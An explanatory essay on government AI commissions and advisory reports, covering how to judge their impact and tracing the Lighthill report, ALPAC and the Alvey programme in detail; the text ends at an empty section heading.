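# Government AI commissions and advisory reports since the 1970s, and what they changed

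## What an AI advisory body is, and how to tell whether it changed anything

An AI advisory body is a commission, committee, task force or single reviewer that a state asks to study artificial intelligence and make recommendations. Its sponsor, the minister, agency or legislature that set it up, decides what to do with them. Governments have used such bodies since the 1960s, when American agencies asked a panel of scientists whether computers could usefully translate foreign texts. Later bodies have studied research funding, foreign competition, ethics, national security and, most recently, the dangers of the most advanced AI systems.

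It is hard to establish whether the advice changes anything, and people who have studied advisory bodies closely disagree. Amy Zegart, a public policy scholar who had analysed 20 years of presidential commissions, told KPBS (2010) that they were "almost worthless in terms of policy impact", though politically very valuable. Jordan Tama, who had studied more than 50 American commissions on national security, argued in The Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) that a surprising number of them had led to important reforms. They may disagree partly because they count different things as impact, so the terms need to be defined before any case is discussed.

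### The kinds of body

The simplest arrangement is the single reviewer. A minister or research council picks one respected person, writes the question and waits for the answer. The mathematician James Lighthill did this kind of review, and his 1973 report was harshly critical of British AI research. The closest comparison with good evidence is the British public inquiry, which usually has one chair, often a judge. Ministers choose the chair and set the inquiry's purpose and scope (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025, *Public inquiries*). No law obliges them to respond. The Inquiries Act 2005 does not even require a government to acknowledge an inquiry's findings, though by convention it publishes a response within about six months (Ireton, 2025, *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*). An informal review has no statute behind it, so a minister can ignore one without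 breaking any rule.

An expert committee divides the work of advising among a panel of specialists. In the United States, Congress, the President or the head of an agency can create one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016). American law is unusual in requiring the government to respond to some of these panels. Under the U.S. Code, the President or a delegate must report to Congress within a year of a presidential advisory committee's public report, with either proposals for action or reasons for inaction.

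Legislatures also create commissions by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary, independent body of several members with an advisory or commemorative role. Congress establishes it, appoints at least some of its members and receives its reports. Since 1989 Congress has created more than 170 of them, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress usually doesn't have to act on a commission's report or respond to it, but it can set stricter rules for itself. Five times it has asked a commission to list military bases for closure and has handled the list under special fast-track procedures, so that no member had to be seen choosing which district lost its base.

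In a parliamentary committee, the politicians do the studying themselves. The House of Commons created its modern system on 25 June 1979, when the Leader of the House moved a motion to appoint 12 committees to examine the main government departments (Norton, *Departmental Select Committees*). Because the legislature sponsors these committees, the government receives advice it did not ask for, but it has promised to answer. Baroness Stowell, then Leader of the House of Lords, told peers that departments aim to reply to select committees within two months (Parallel Parliament, *Select Committee Reports*).

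A standing council differs from an expert committee mainly in that it lasts longer. Ministers or agency heads appoint its members for a term and can consult them repeatedly as new questions arise. The rules that created the council determine whether its sponsor must respond to its advice. In the United States, a council that advises the President can fall under the same one-year rule as other presidential advisory committees.

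The AI safety institute is the newest kind of advisory body and fits the category least well. It is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without regulatory powers. Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute* records that the Science Secretary established Britain's on 2 November 2023 out of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce. The minister presented the plan to Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests leading systems before companies release them and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Its own website places it inside the science department, while its page on the government's main site lists it under the Cabinet Office. Either way, it is part of the government it advises, so its advice can pass between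 colleagues without a published recommendation or reply. This makes its influence harder to trace than a commission's.

### Four steps from advice to effect

Advice can be traced through four steps, each with its own kind of evidence. First, a body recommends something in its report. Second, the government accepts the recommendation by stating its agreement, usually in a formal response. Third, somebody implements it, and the evidence is a law, a budget line, an office or a programme. Finally, the action has an effect, which somebody has to measure.

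An invented example shows how far apart the last two steps can be. A health minister worries that public hospitals cannot find engineers to check the AI systems that read their scans, and appoints a panel. Its only recommendation is to fund 100 new master's places a year in medical AI. The minister accepts it within a month, the next budget contains the money, the universities fill every place, and an official tracker lists the recommendation as complete. Five years later the hospitals have as many empty posts as before. Each year, 80 of the 100 places had gone to students who would have taken similar courses anyway, and most of the other 20 graduates went to software companies that paid twice the hospital wage. The panel had mistaken a pay problem for a training problem, so its report succeeded on the first three steps without reducing the shortage.

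Real advice more often fails before it is fully carried out. Ireton observes that British governments commonly accept an inquiry's recommendations in principle and then carry them out partially, late, in diluted form or not at all. Lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining deaths of babies at an English hospital, reviewed 29 earlier inquiries. According to McKee and colleagues, the lawyers found that public bodies had adopted only 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, a little over a fifth.

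That fraction is an implementation rate, the share of a report's recommendations that somebody carried out, as judged by a stated rule. The rate depends heavily on the rule. Ireton notes that some Australian inquiries with an independent monitor reached 100 per cent, but only of the recommendations the government had accepted. A government that accepts 8 of 20 recommendations and carries out all 8 has a rate of 100 per cent by that rule and 40 per cent if all 20 count.

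It also matters who judges whether anything changed. Britain now has a public tracker of inquiry recommendations, as Baroness Anderson confirmed in a ministerial answer of March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2026), but Ireton points out that it relies on what departments report about themselves. The Australian monitors visit sites, speak to the people doing the work, and ask whether a measure is achieving what the inquiry intended as well as whether it exists. In the invented country, a monitor would have visited a hospital and asked about vacancies.

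### What would have happened anyway

An improvement measured after a report may have had other causes. Suppose the hospitals' vacancies halved after the panel reported, but the health ministry had agreed a large pay rise for hospital engineers before the panel first met. Most of the improvement might then have nothing to do with the report. What would have happened without the report is called its counterfactual, and the report's effect is the difference between the counterfactual and what actually happened.

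An implementation rate can greatly overstate what a report changed. Suppose a government carries out 15 of a report's 20 recommendations, a rate of 75 per cent. Suppose also that 14 of the 20 were already in the department's plans, and that without the report it would have carried out 13 of those and none of the others. The report then accounts for only 2 of the 15 actions. Its contribution is 10 percentage points, the 75 per cent carried out with the report minus the 65 per cent that would have been carried out without it.

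Easy recommendations push the rate up in this way. Meg Russell's study of seven House of Commons committees, summarised in the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*, found that around 40 per cent of recommendations asked for a small policy change or for existing policy to continue. The government was more likely to accept and carry out these small requests, so a committee that cared only about its score could improve it by asking for less. The rate can also rise without any such motive. Ireton advises inquiries to make few, precisely aimed recommendations because those stand a better chance, which is probably good advice. A rising rate would therefore not show whether a body had become more useful or was only asking for less.

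A minister who already intends to fund AI research may appoint a panel of AI researchers, receive a call for more funding, and accept it as if persuaded. There is little direct evidence of such intentions, but pressure on people who do commissioned work is better documented. The LSE GV314 Group, a research team at the London School of Economics, surveyed 205 academics who had recently completed research for British government departments. It found that sponsors made significant efforts to get politically convenient results at several stages, from choosing which policies to evaluate to writing up the research. The researchers mostly seem to have resisted, with varying success. The finding applies only partly to public commissions, because their members have reputations and a press audience.

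Sponsors can also lose control of a commission without its report changing what the government does. Tama describes the commission on urban riots that President Lyndon Johnson appointed in 1967, headed by Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois. Its report blamed white society for the ghetto, embarrassed the president and sold more than two million copies, but led to no significant change in policy.

The opposite case is the commission on national security led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. It warned in January 2001 of a direct attack on American soil, and the new administration largely ignored it. Judged by its implementation rate that summer, the commission had failed. After the attacks of September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced legislation based on its main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002, with some 180,000 staff. A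 congressional aide told Tama that without the commission there would have been no department. The aide was close to events, so the claim deserves some weight, but the attacks alone might well have led Congress to merge the agencies. It is easier to believe that the commission influenced the shape of the department than that the department would not have existed without it.

Investigators cannot observe what a government would have done without a report, so they rely on indirect evidence. They search departmental files for plans older than the report, and statutes for wording that appears in the report and nowhere earlier. They also ask officials what they would have done without it, though people tend to remember their own actions favourably. Comparing the country with a similar one that commissioned no report helps a little, but governments that ask for advice on AI are often already inclined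 to act on it.

### The uses of a report

An implementation rate also leaves out every use of a report other than carrying out its recommendations. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) draws on the work of the American sociologist Carol Weiss to distinguish three uses of research. In instrumental use, officials apply findings directly to a particular decision. In conceptual use, the research changes how they think about a problem without determining any one decision. Tactical use is strategic or symbolic, as when a government wants a report mainly as cover for a decision.

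Weiss thought that research rarely settles government decisions directly. In a 1977 article, *Research for Policy's Sake*, she argued that officials use research less to find solutions than, in words that Conaway quotes, "to orient themselves to problems". Her 1979 article, summarised on AcaWiki's page *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, listed the conditions a commissioned study must meet to settle a decision. The decision must be well defined, and the people making it must have the authority to do so. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must know which information is missing. The research must fit the circumstances of the choice, produce clear and well-supported findings, and arrive while the decision-makers are still deciding. They must understand it, and it must not offend strong political interests. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect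 this to happen regularly. She found that when studies did decide something, it was usually a narrow matter at a low level of government.

An advisory body looks like an attempt to create the conditions on that list. The sponsor defines the question, sets a deadline and is waiting when the report arrives. But appointing a panel does nothing about the last condition, which concerns strong political interests, and the most important recommendations are the most likely to conflict with those interests.

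Conceptual use works slowly. Weiss described ideas from research percolating through informed people until they shape how a society sees an issue, but she did not assume the ideas would be sound. Wrong generalisations spread too, and sensational findings crowd out careful ones. An AI report that leads a generation of officials to see the technology as an industrial race, or as a safety problem, may matter more than one whose recommendations are all funded, and may also do more harm. Its influence will show in the vocabulary of later documents, often without acknowledgement.

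The summary of Weiss describes two ways of using research as cover. In what she called the political model, officials have already taken a position and use the findings as ammunition. In the tactical model, the findings hardly matter, because an agency under attack can simply answer that a study is in progress. Critics of American commissions make a similar charge, which the Congressional Research Service records as "blame avoidance". They say legislators take credit for addressing a controversy and leave the commission to answer for anything unpopular. Reports that serve as cover can still be welcomed in speeches and have their recommendations accepted, which makes them easy to mistake for successes.

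### Bodies from 1966 to 2026

The year given is that of the main report or, for a body meant to continue, the year it began work.

| Year | Body | Country | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee | United States | National Science Foundation, Department of Defense and CIA |
| 1973 | Lighthill report | United Kingdom | Science Research Council |
| 1981 | Fifth Generation computer study committee | Japan | Ministry of International Trade and Industry |
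| 1982 | Alvey Committee | United Kingdom | Department of Industry |
| 2017 | Hall–Pesenti review | United Kingdom | Business and Culture Secretaries |
| 2018 | Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | United Kingdom | House of Lords |
| 2019 | High-Level Expert Group on AI | European Union | European Commission |
| 2019 | AI Council | United Kingdom | Business and Culture departments |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | United States | Congress |
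| 2022 | National AI Advisory Committee | United States | Congress, through the Department of Commerce |
| 2023 | AI Safety Institute (now AI Security Institute) | United Kingdom | Science Secretary |
| 2023 | AI Safety Institute | United States | Department of Commerce |
| 2024 | High-level Advisory Body on AI | United Nations | Secretary-General |
| 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan (Matt Clifford) | United Kingdom | Science Secretary |
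| 2025 | Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models | United States (California) | Governor of California |
| 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | United Nations | General Assembly |

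## Archives: the Lighthill report and British AI research after 1973

Histories of AI often blame the Lighthill report for the slump in British AI research during the 1970s. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote it for the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, which published it in early 1973. Historians can study the dispute through the papers of its two main antagonists. University College London holds Lighthill's, and the British Library holds those of Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh. The historian of science Jon Agar used both collections in *What is science for?* (2020) to establish why the council wanted a report and why Lighthill wrote the one he did.

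### A reviewer from outside the field

Michie began in 1963 with a small group in an Edinburgh flat. Three years later the university made him director of a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, and a large council grant brought in the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. The three disagreed about the department's purpose. Michie wanted principles for building intelligent robots, while the other two wanted computer models that would help to explain the mind. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), by an archivist at the Royal Society, also describes friction over who should do the administration and who could use the computers. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970.

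Jim Howe, who was close to events because he had taken over Gregory's group, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council heard of the discord and called in Lighthill in response. Bushell adds a financial reason, that Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, were both pressing for expensive American computers. In his introduction, Lighthill mentions only the growing number of grant applications, which came from so many disciplines that the council needed a general view. All three reasons could easily be true.

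Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, approached Lighthill by letter on 20 September 1971. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment and was famous for his work on fluid flow. He claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. He read the literature, visited Edinburgh and consulted scientists in several fields, many of whom worked outside AI. He later estimated his expenses at £491.40, for 39 whole days at £12.60 a day. He called the result a "highly personal view" by a lay person, and left out a summary because he thought such a report was valuable only to people who read all of it.

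He also called it independent. Agar's most important finding is that the council gave the inquiry a preliminary steer. Bushell describes this as "quite a strong steer" about the findings the council expected. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, the council's specific purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The evidence for steering is good, since Agar worked from the correspondence between Flowers and Lighthill, but a settled plan to close one laboratory is harder to establish. A chairman might well want a sceptical opinion before buying American computers, even if he had not decided what to do about the people asking for them.

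The council's steer may not have changed much, because Lighthill, Agar argues, believed throughout his career that the best research was tightly coupled to practical problems. He once held back a pioneering paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. In 1966 he and an electronics executive who shared his enthusiasm for applied science wrote a minority report for a review of Culham Laboratory, Britain's nuclear fusion centre.

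### Three categories and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose in his report, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces with the replies. Category A, advanced automation, covered work to replace people with machines at particular tasks, such as reading typescript or recognising speech. Category C covered the use of computers to build and test theories of the central nervous system, which psychologists and biologists could check against their own data.

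Category B covered the work between A and C. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" for any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included chess programs and programs that stacked simulated blocks on a simulated table. The bridge mattered to him because he thought A and C had little else in common. If category B carried useful ideas between them, AI was a single field and the council could treat it as one. Otherwise, A belonged with control engineering and C with the life sciences.

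Agar found it ironic that Lighthill's scheme resembled a diagram in Michie's own survey of computing research, which the council had published in 1965. The diagram showed the subject as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, the nervous system at the other, and a bar marked with a question mark joining them. The two pictures are so alike that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose work he criticised.

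Lighthill acknowledged that research in categories A and C had made respectable progress, though much less than the researchers had hoped. He found the record of general-purpose programs in category B "wholly discouraging". He thought the main cause was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by searching must consider the choices open to it, then the choices that follow from each of those, and so on. With ten choices at every step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and a trillion sequences of twelve. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

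Researchers escaped the combinatorial explosion by using heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a program towards promising choices. Lighthill objected that these rules came from people. The best chess programs of 1972 played like a good county club player, and he credited this to the human knowledge in the formula that scored each position, with the computer supplying speed and reliability. He saw the same pattern in other programs, which succeeded when their designers built in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. His example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from mass spectrometer readings.

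The best evidence against Lighthill's view was a new program by Terry Winograd at MIT, which could converse in typed English about blocks on a table and move them when instructed. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had revived their belief in AI as a single subject. He praised the program in a postscript but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for a slow conversation about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider world.

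### A report without recommendations

Lighthill gave the council almost nothing to formally accept or refuse. He said he was offering general considerations, not "detailed costed recommendations", and left decisions about projects to the council's boards and committees. But he predicted that over the next 25 years categories A and C would draw closer to engineering and biology, while category B might lose prestige and eventually funding. Readers who controlled the funding could easily take this prediction as advice.

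Nobody can calculate an implementation rate for a report of this kind. Before publication, Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research, which the council had already read. The public therefore argued about the field in general.

The council also had contrary advice from its own experts. In 1972 the long-range panel of its Computing Science Committee, made up of computer professionals, had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Lighthill's was one opinion among several, as he said himself, but it is the one people remember.

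### The replies

A contact whom Agar identifies only as "J" sent Michie the first 35 pages of Flowers's submission to the council, and by August 1972 Michie had written a rebuttal. The council then printed Lighthill's survey with comments by four scientists, including Michie, to stimulate discussion before it decided on future support.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the fullest defence. He said that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He considered this a scientific question in its own right, whether or not the mechanisms were useful or the brain used them. He also said that AI researchers had understood the combinatorial explosion for years and were already working on finding good heuristics. He predicted that without B, categories A and C would run short of ideas and trained people.

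Sutherland rated British work much lower, about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He thought even £1 million spent at once would not be profitable, because Britain had too few first-class researchers to use it. He proposed that young scientists train in America and return to a compatible American computer, and that anyone of real ability receive generous support for five to seven years. These proposals were more concrete than anything in Lighthill's survey.

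Michie concentrated on Lighthill's methods. Lighthill thanked about fifty people in the survey, including the leading Americans, but according to Michie he had only read the Americans' papers and had never asked for their opinions. Michie also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the experimental robots when he visited Edinburgh. He wrote that a robot was test equipment for a theory, much as a wind tunnel is in aerodynamics, Lighthill's own subject.

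Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, agreed with Lighthill. He thought that many of the programming ideas claimed for category B had originated elsewhere, and that "artificial intelligence" was too vague a label to have a policy about. He believed it would be disastrous either to refuse the whole field support or to give it privileged access to money. Needham also pointed out that the argument depended on whether there were general principles for using heuristics still to be found. People who believed there were had a good reason to fund category B. Lighthill suspected that no such principles existed, and Needham thought there was little to find. Sutherland replied that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go, and called Lighthill's doubt "almost an act of faith".

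Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague, mostly supported Lighthill. He thought the main justification for AI was what it revealed about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. His support was a little more qualified than Bushell implies in putting him "firmly on Lighthill's side". He complained that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software, and he had some sympathy with Sutherland's redefinition of category B.

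The sharpest criticism came from John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he argued that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving apart from both applications and brains. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had praised a conventional automatic landing system for aircraft as evidence that industry could manage without AI. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that an aircraft looking for a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

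"Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," McCarthy concluded, but he also criticized the field himself. He wrote that researchers would make a computer do something new and publish the result without explaining how the program worked, and that inventors of general schemes had promised too much. He judged the field "only moderately successful". The two men were therefore closer in their view of AI's past disappointments than the tone of the argument suggests. They disagreed about whether there was a science of intelligence to pursue, and 39 days of reading and consultation was a short time to settle that question.

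### Whether the report ended British AI research

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" after the report. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade. Chilton Computing's introduction has nearly the same sentence, so whoever wrote one had probably read the other. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, call the years after 1973 "a lean time", but they based their chronology heavily on Howe. These accounts may therefore rest largely on his. Howe was well placed to describe the period, since he led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, but he was also competing for funding during the lean years.

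Williams and colleagues report that the Edinburgh department had only four academic staff by 1979, and Howe says that it grew from 4 to 15 after the government launched its Alvey programme in 1983. These numbers show a recovery, but neither account gives a total for 1973 from which to measure a fall. The 1979 figure may also exaggerate the damage, because two leading theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to Edinburgh's computer science department that year. Michie had been in a separate unit since 1974, and Longuet-Higgins had taken his work to Sussex. The council's annual spending on AI grants would test the claim much better, but none of these accounts gives it.

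AI research continued at Edinburgh after the Lighthill report. Williams and colleagues date the Freddy II project from 1973 to 1976, although the robot, which could assemble wooden toys from a heap of parts, was the kind of work Lighthill had condemned. David Warren and his colleagues then built the compiler that helped to spread Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of neural networks, completed his doctorate there in 1977. The department taught its first undergraduate course in 1974/75, and Bundy (1983), in *Edinburgh AI Dept*, described steady growth in its teaching since then.

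The evidence for an international collapse is weaker still. According to Communications of the ACM, SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when the report appeared and about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. This growth is weak evidence about British grants, but it is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from AI. American laboratories had a separate funding problem, because in 1973 Congress stopped the Defense Department's research agency from paying for work without direct military relevance.

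Edinburgh's quarrels also weaken the case against Lighthill. The university had already reorganised AI once, after Gregory resigned in 1970, but the new structure failed to calm the senior staff. It then appointed a committee under Norman Feather, which in 1974 advised keeping AI research but merging the existing groups into a single department, with a separate unit for Michie. James Fleck's 1982 history of the field, which Agar quotes, adds that colleagues with heavy teaching loads resented a group that had so much talent and publicity but did little teaching. The new department soon began to teach undergraduates, which fits Fleck's explanation.

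### The 1982 review and Lighthill's answer

In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer finished a new review of British AI research. Among other things, they recommended strengthening Edinburgh through a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Lighthill had thanked both men for their help in 1972, and Needham had publicly agreed with him, so their support for rebuilding Edinburgh is better evidence that the department had become too weak than the same request from Michie would have been.

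John Kingman, who now chaired the council, wrote to Lighthill about the subject that month. Lighthill replied on 17 November and expressed no regret. He blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and he claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He wrote that the atmosphere it created had allowed the university to arrange its main AI work satisfactorily while Michie, who had accepted early retirement that year, "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill also objected to letting AI "dabble in the neurosciences", which were prospering, at the expense of struggling British industry.

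Lighthill was defending his own record ten years after the event, so his letter is poor evidence that Edinburgh had flourished. A flourishing department would hardly have needed a significant upgrade. The letter is better evidence of what good he thought his report had done. His opponent Michie gave a matching account in *Lighthill 17 years on*, calling the result a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built practical systems. Both men agreed that the report had separated researchers, but they disagreed about whether that was good.

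*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) suggests how a report without recommendations could have such force. Lam, a former civil servant, had sat on a government research board and, in the same period, on a jury. Members of both were reluctant to commit themselves until somebody expressed a strong view, which the rest then supported. He thought Lighthill's report had worked in this way, mostly on people who had not read it. Without it, he suggested, decisions about AI would have kept wavering somewhat at random. This comes close to what Weiss called conceptual use. However, Lam was reasoning from his experience on a different board and had no inside knowledge of the one concerned with Lighthill's report.

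Agar's counterfactual is about as good as anyone has offered, because archives are a poor source for what might have happened. He found the chairman's letter, the expenses claim and the leaked submission, and from them he could reconstruct motives and pressure that the published report conceals. No one's papers record what the council would have done without Lighthill, because nobody had to decide it. The expense of American computers and the feuding at Edinburgh might have led to cuts anyway. But the council's own panel had asked for more support, and a different reviewer might have agreed. The report probably affected AI's reputation and Michie's position more than the total amount of British AI research, but without the grant figures that is only a judgement.

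Lam compared Lighthill's forecasts with the state of the art in 1990 and found them more right than wrong. They were, in Lam's view, mostly right about handwriting and continuous speech but too pessimistic about machine translation. Lam acknowledged, however, that a forecast of slow progress may come true partly because funders believed it.

### ALPAC, the American precedent

American machine translation researchers had a similar experience in 1966, when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported on progress in their field. The committee, whose sponsors were the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, concluded that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, with no early prospect of improvement. It advised the agencies to support computational linguistics as a science and to develop tools to help human translators.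 According to Communications of the ACM, American funding for machine translation then dried up.

ALPAC had a much better chance than Lighthill of settling a decision because its question was narrow, it could compare the machines with the price of a human translator, and its sponsors controlled much of the money. Lighthill cited its report as a careful review whose conclusion nothing since had shaken. Needham protested that machine translation had failed as a technology but was not worthless as research. Techopedia largely attributes an "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980 to the two reports together, although ALPAC's appeared eight years before that winter is supposed to have begun.

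John Hutchins, the historian of machine translation, re-examined the ALPAC report in 1996 and found that the committee had considered little beyond the American government's need to read Russian documents, neglecting other languages and other users. Some of those users later got machine translation. Lam reported that by 1990 several systems were on sale and the European Commission was developing one, Systran, for its official papers. People still had to correct the translations, one of which rendered "satellite channel" as the French name for the English Channel. ALPAC had recommended roughly this kind of system, which helped translators without replacing them.

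## Evaluations: Britain's Alvey programme, 1982 to 1991

Unlike Lighthill's report, Britain's next major inquiry into AI produced costed proposals, and ministers adopted most of them. John Alvey, head of research and development at British Telecom, chaired the committee. In September 1982 it proposed a five-year national research programme in advanced information technology, including AI, and the programme that followed took his name. Several people then evaluated the programme using different methods, so readers can follow the committee's advice through all four steps, from recommendation to effect.

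### Why the industry asked for a committee

The fullest account of how the Alvey programme came about is Keliher's doctoral thesis, *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987). Keliher interviewed 61 industrialists, officials, academics and others while the programme was still running, and found that its origins lay in a threatened budget cut in September 1981. The more familiar explanation is that Britain was responding to Japan. In October 1981 a British team attended the Tokyo launch of the Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build a new kind of computer for AI, and came home worried.

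In September 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council, which had sponsored the Lighthill report under an earlier name, planned to cut spending on microelectronics research by 25 per cent over the next five years. Laurence Clarke, an executive at the electronics company GEC who chaired one of the council's committees, wanted to stop the cut. So did David Thomas, who worked at one of its laboratories. They decided their best chance was to propose a national programme large enough to need far more money. Donald Michie, Lighthill's old opponent, had also been lobbying that year for a programme in "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which most people took to be AI under a new name. The Japanese project gave all three a much stronger argument for a programme.

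Clarke chaired a four-day workshop at Abingdon in January 1982. Its members outlined a five-year, £250 million programme, directed mainly at AI, in which the state would pay the whole cost of long-range research. At the end of the month, the team that had visited Tokyo reported to the heads of the main British firms. The firms asked for a committee of inquiry, and executives of GEC and Ferranti suggested Alvey, whom they knew from his years in defence procurement.

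Lighthill came from outside the field, but the members of Alvey's committee were mostly insiders. Half of the twelve worked for computer, electronics or telecommunications companies. The committee had nobody from a university until the day after its first meeting, when it invited Roger Needham, who had sided with Lighthill.

The committee took its four technical areas from the Abingdon workshop, and the industrialist who prepared its section on microchips told Keliher that he had mostly edited a draft written for a European programme. The committee listed 115 organisations that had given it substantive evidence, but Keliher's interviewees left him with the impression that it would have proposed much the same programme without their evidence. The committee's effect is hard to judge because a good part of the plan existed before anyone appointed it. Its main contribution was the agreement of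 rival firms, without which ministers would probably have paid for much less.

### What the committee proposed and what ministers accepted

The committee organised the programme around four "enabling technologies". Very large-scale integration, or VLSI, meant putting far more circuits on each microchip. Software engineering meant making programming more disciplined, with formal methods and reusable parts. The man-machine interface covered speech, displays and anything else that made computers easier to use. Intelligent knowledge-based systems, the AI part, were programs meant to imitate human reasoning.

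The costed plan came to £352 million, usually rounded to £350 million. Chips were to receive £90 million and software £70 million. AI was to receive only £26 million, about 7 per cent of the total, although the Abingdon workshop had treated it as the main purpose of the programme. Keliher attributes AI's lower priority to the committee's membership, because AI researchers worked mostly in universities while the chip makers and software houses had seats on the committee. The chip makers and software houses could not agree which of them mattered more, so the committee gave both more than the workshop had.

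Competing firms were to work with each other and with universities on "pre-competitive" research, roughly, work so far from a product that rivals would not mind sharing it. The committee never defined the term, and a prominent scientist told Keliher that nobody knew what it meant. A small directorate inside the Department of Industry, staffed mainly from outside the civil service, would run the programme.

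The proposal then spent almost eight months in Whitehall. The report contained no cost-benefit analysis, and a former official at the centre of government told Keliher that it was "slightly amateurish". In what they called the Red Jelly Test, Treasury officials replaced the name of the technology in such proposals with "red jelly". If the argument still read just as well, they concluded that the department had not made a case for that particular technology. Alvey's proposals apparently passed. The Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, to ask for evidence that firms would lend their staff.

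Ministers objected to one part of the committee's proposal, the share of firms' costs that the state would pay. The committee had asked for 90 per cent where a firm would have to share its results very widely, and 50 per cent for other industrial research. Treasury officials hoped to settle on an average of 60 per cent. According to one official, Thatcher said "fifty or nothing".

Patrick Jenkin, the Industry Secretary, announced the decision on 28 April 1983. Lord Trefgarne repeated Jenkin's statement in the Lords, and the official record, Hansard (1983), also includes the peers' objections. The table compares the main proposals with the decision.

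| Subject | Committee, 1982 | Ministers, 28 April 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas | Four enabling technologies | All four |
| Size | About £350 million over five years | The same, if firms paid their share and the research made progress |
| Public money | About two-thirds of the total, or £234 million | About £200 million |
| State's share of firms' costs | 90% where results had to be widely shared, 50% otherwise | 50% for everything |
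| State's share of university costs | 100% | 100% |
| Management | Small directorate in the Department of Industry | The same, under a small board of industrialists |
| Education | More graduates and university staff in information technology | Nothing in the statement |

Under the new rule, the government would pay for all of the universities' £50 million of research and half of the firms' £300 million, a total of £200 million. Jenkin's reason for the change was that a firm paying only a tenth of the cost would not be committed enough, and that the research might drift away from what industry needed. This was a sensible worry, but the change was large for firms that had qualified for the higher rate. On a £1 million project, such a firm would now pay £500,000 instead of the £100,000 the committee had proposed.

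Lord Bruce of Donington asked whether 50 per cent funding would discourage smaller firms. A senior industrialist later told Keliher that it had shut out all the small firms and most of the medium-sized ones. He was exaggerating, since 115 firms took part, but Keliher also concluded that the programme favoured the largest. Keliher thought the lower rate had weakened the directorate's control over research as well. If it had paid 90 per cent, it could have told GEC what to research and taken the money to Plessey if GEC refused, but at 50 per cent the companies had much more say.

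It is also unclear how much of the £200 million was new. Jenkin said that over the period of the current spending plans the money would "not add to existing allocations". That may mean only that the Treasury had already allowed for it, because the department had negotiated it the previous autumn, or it may mean that some of it came from other research.

A separate programme partly filled the gap on education. When Lord Avebury pressed the point, the Earl of Swinton replied in writing, in Hansard (1983) for 11 May, that the Education Secretary had announced the programme in December 1982. It included 70 new university posts and 1,000 extra postgraduate studentships for the coming year. The committee had published its report only two months before the announcement, so officials may well have planned the programme without drawing on the report.

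### How the directorate worked

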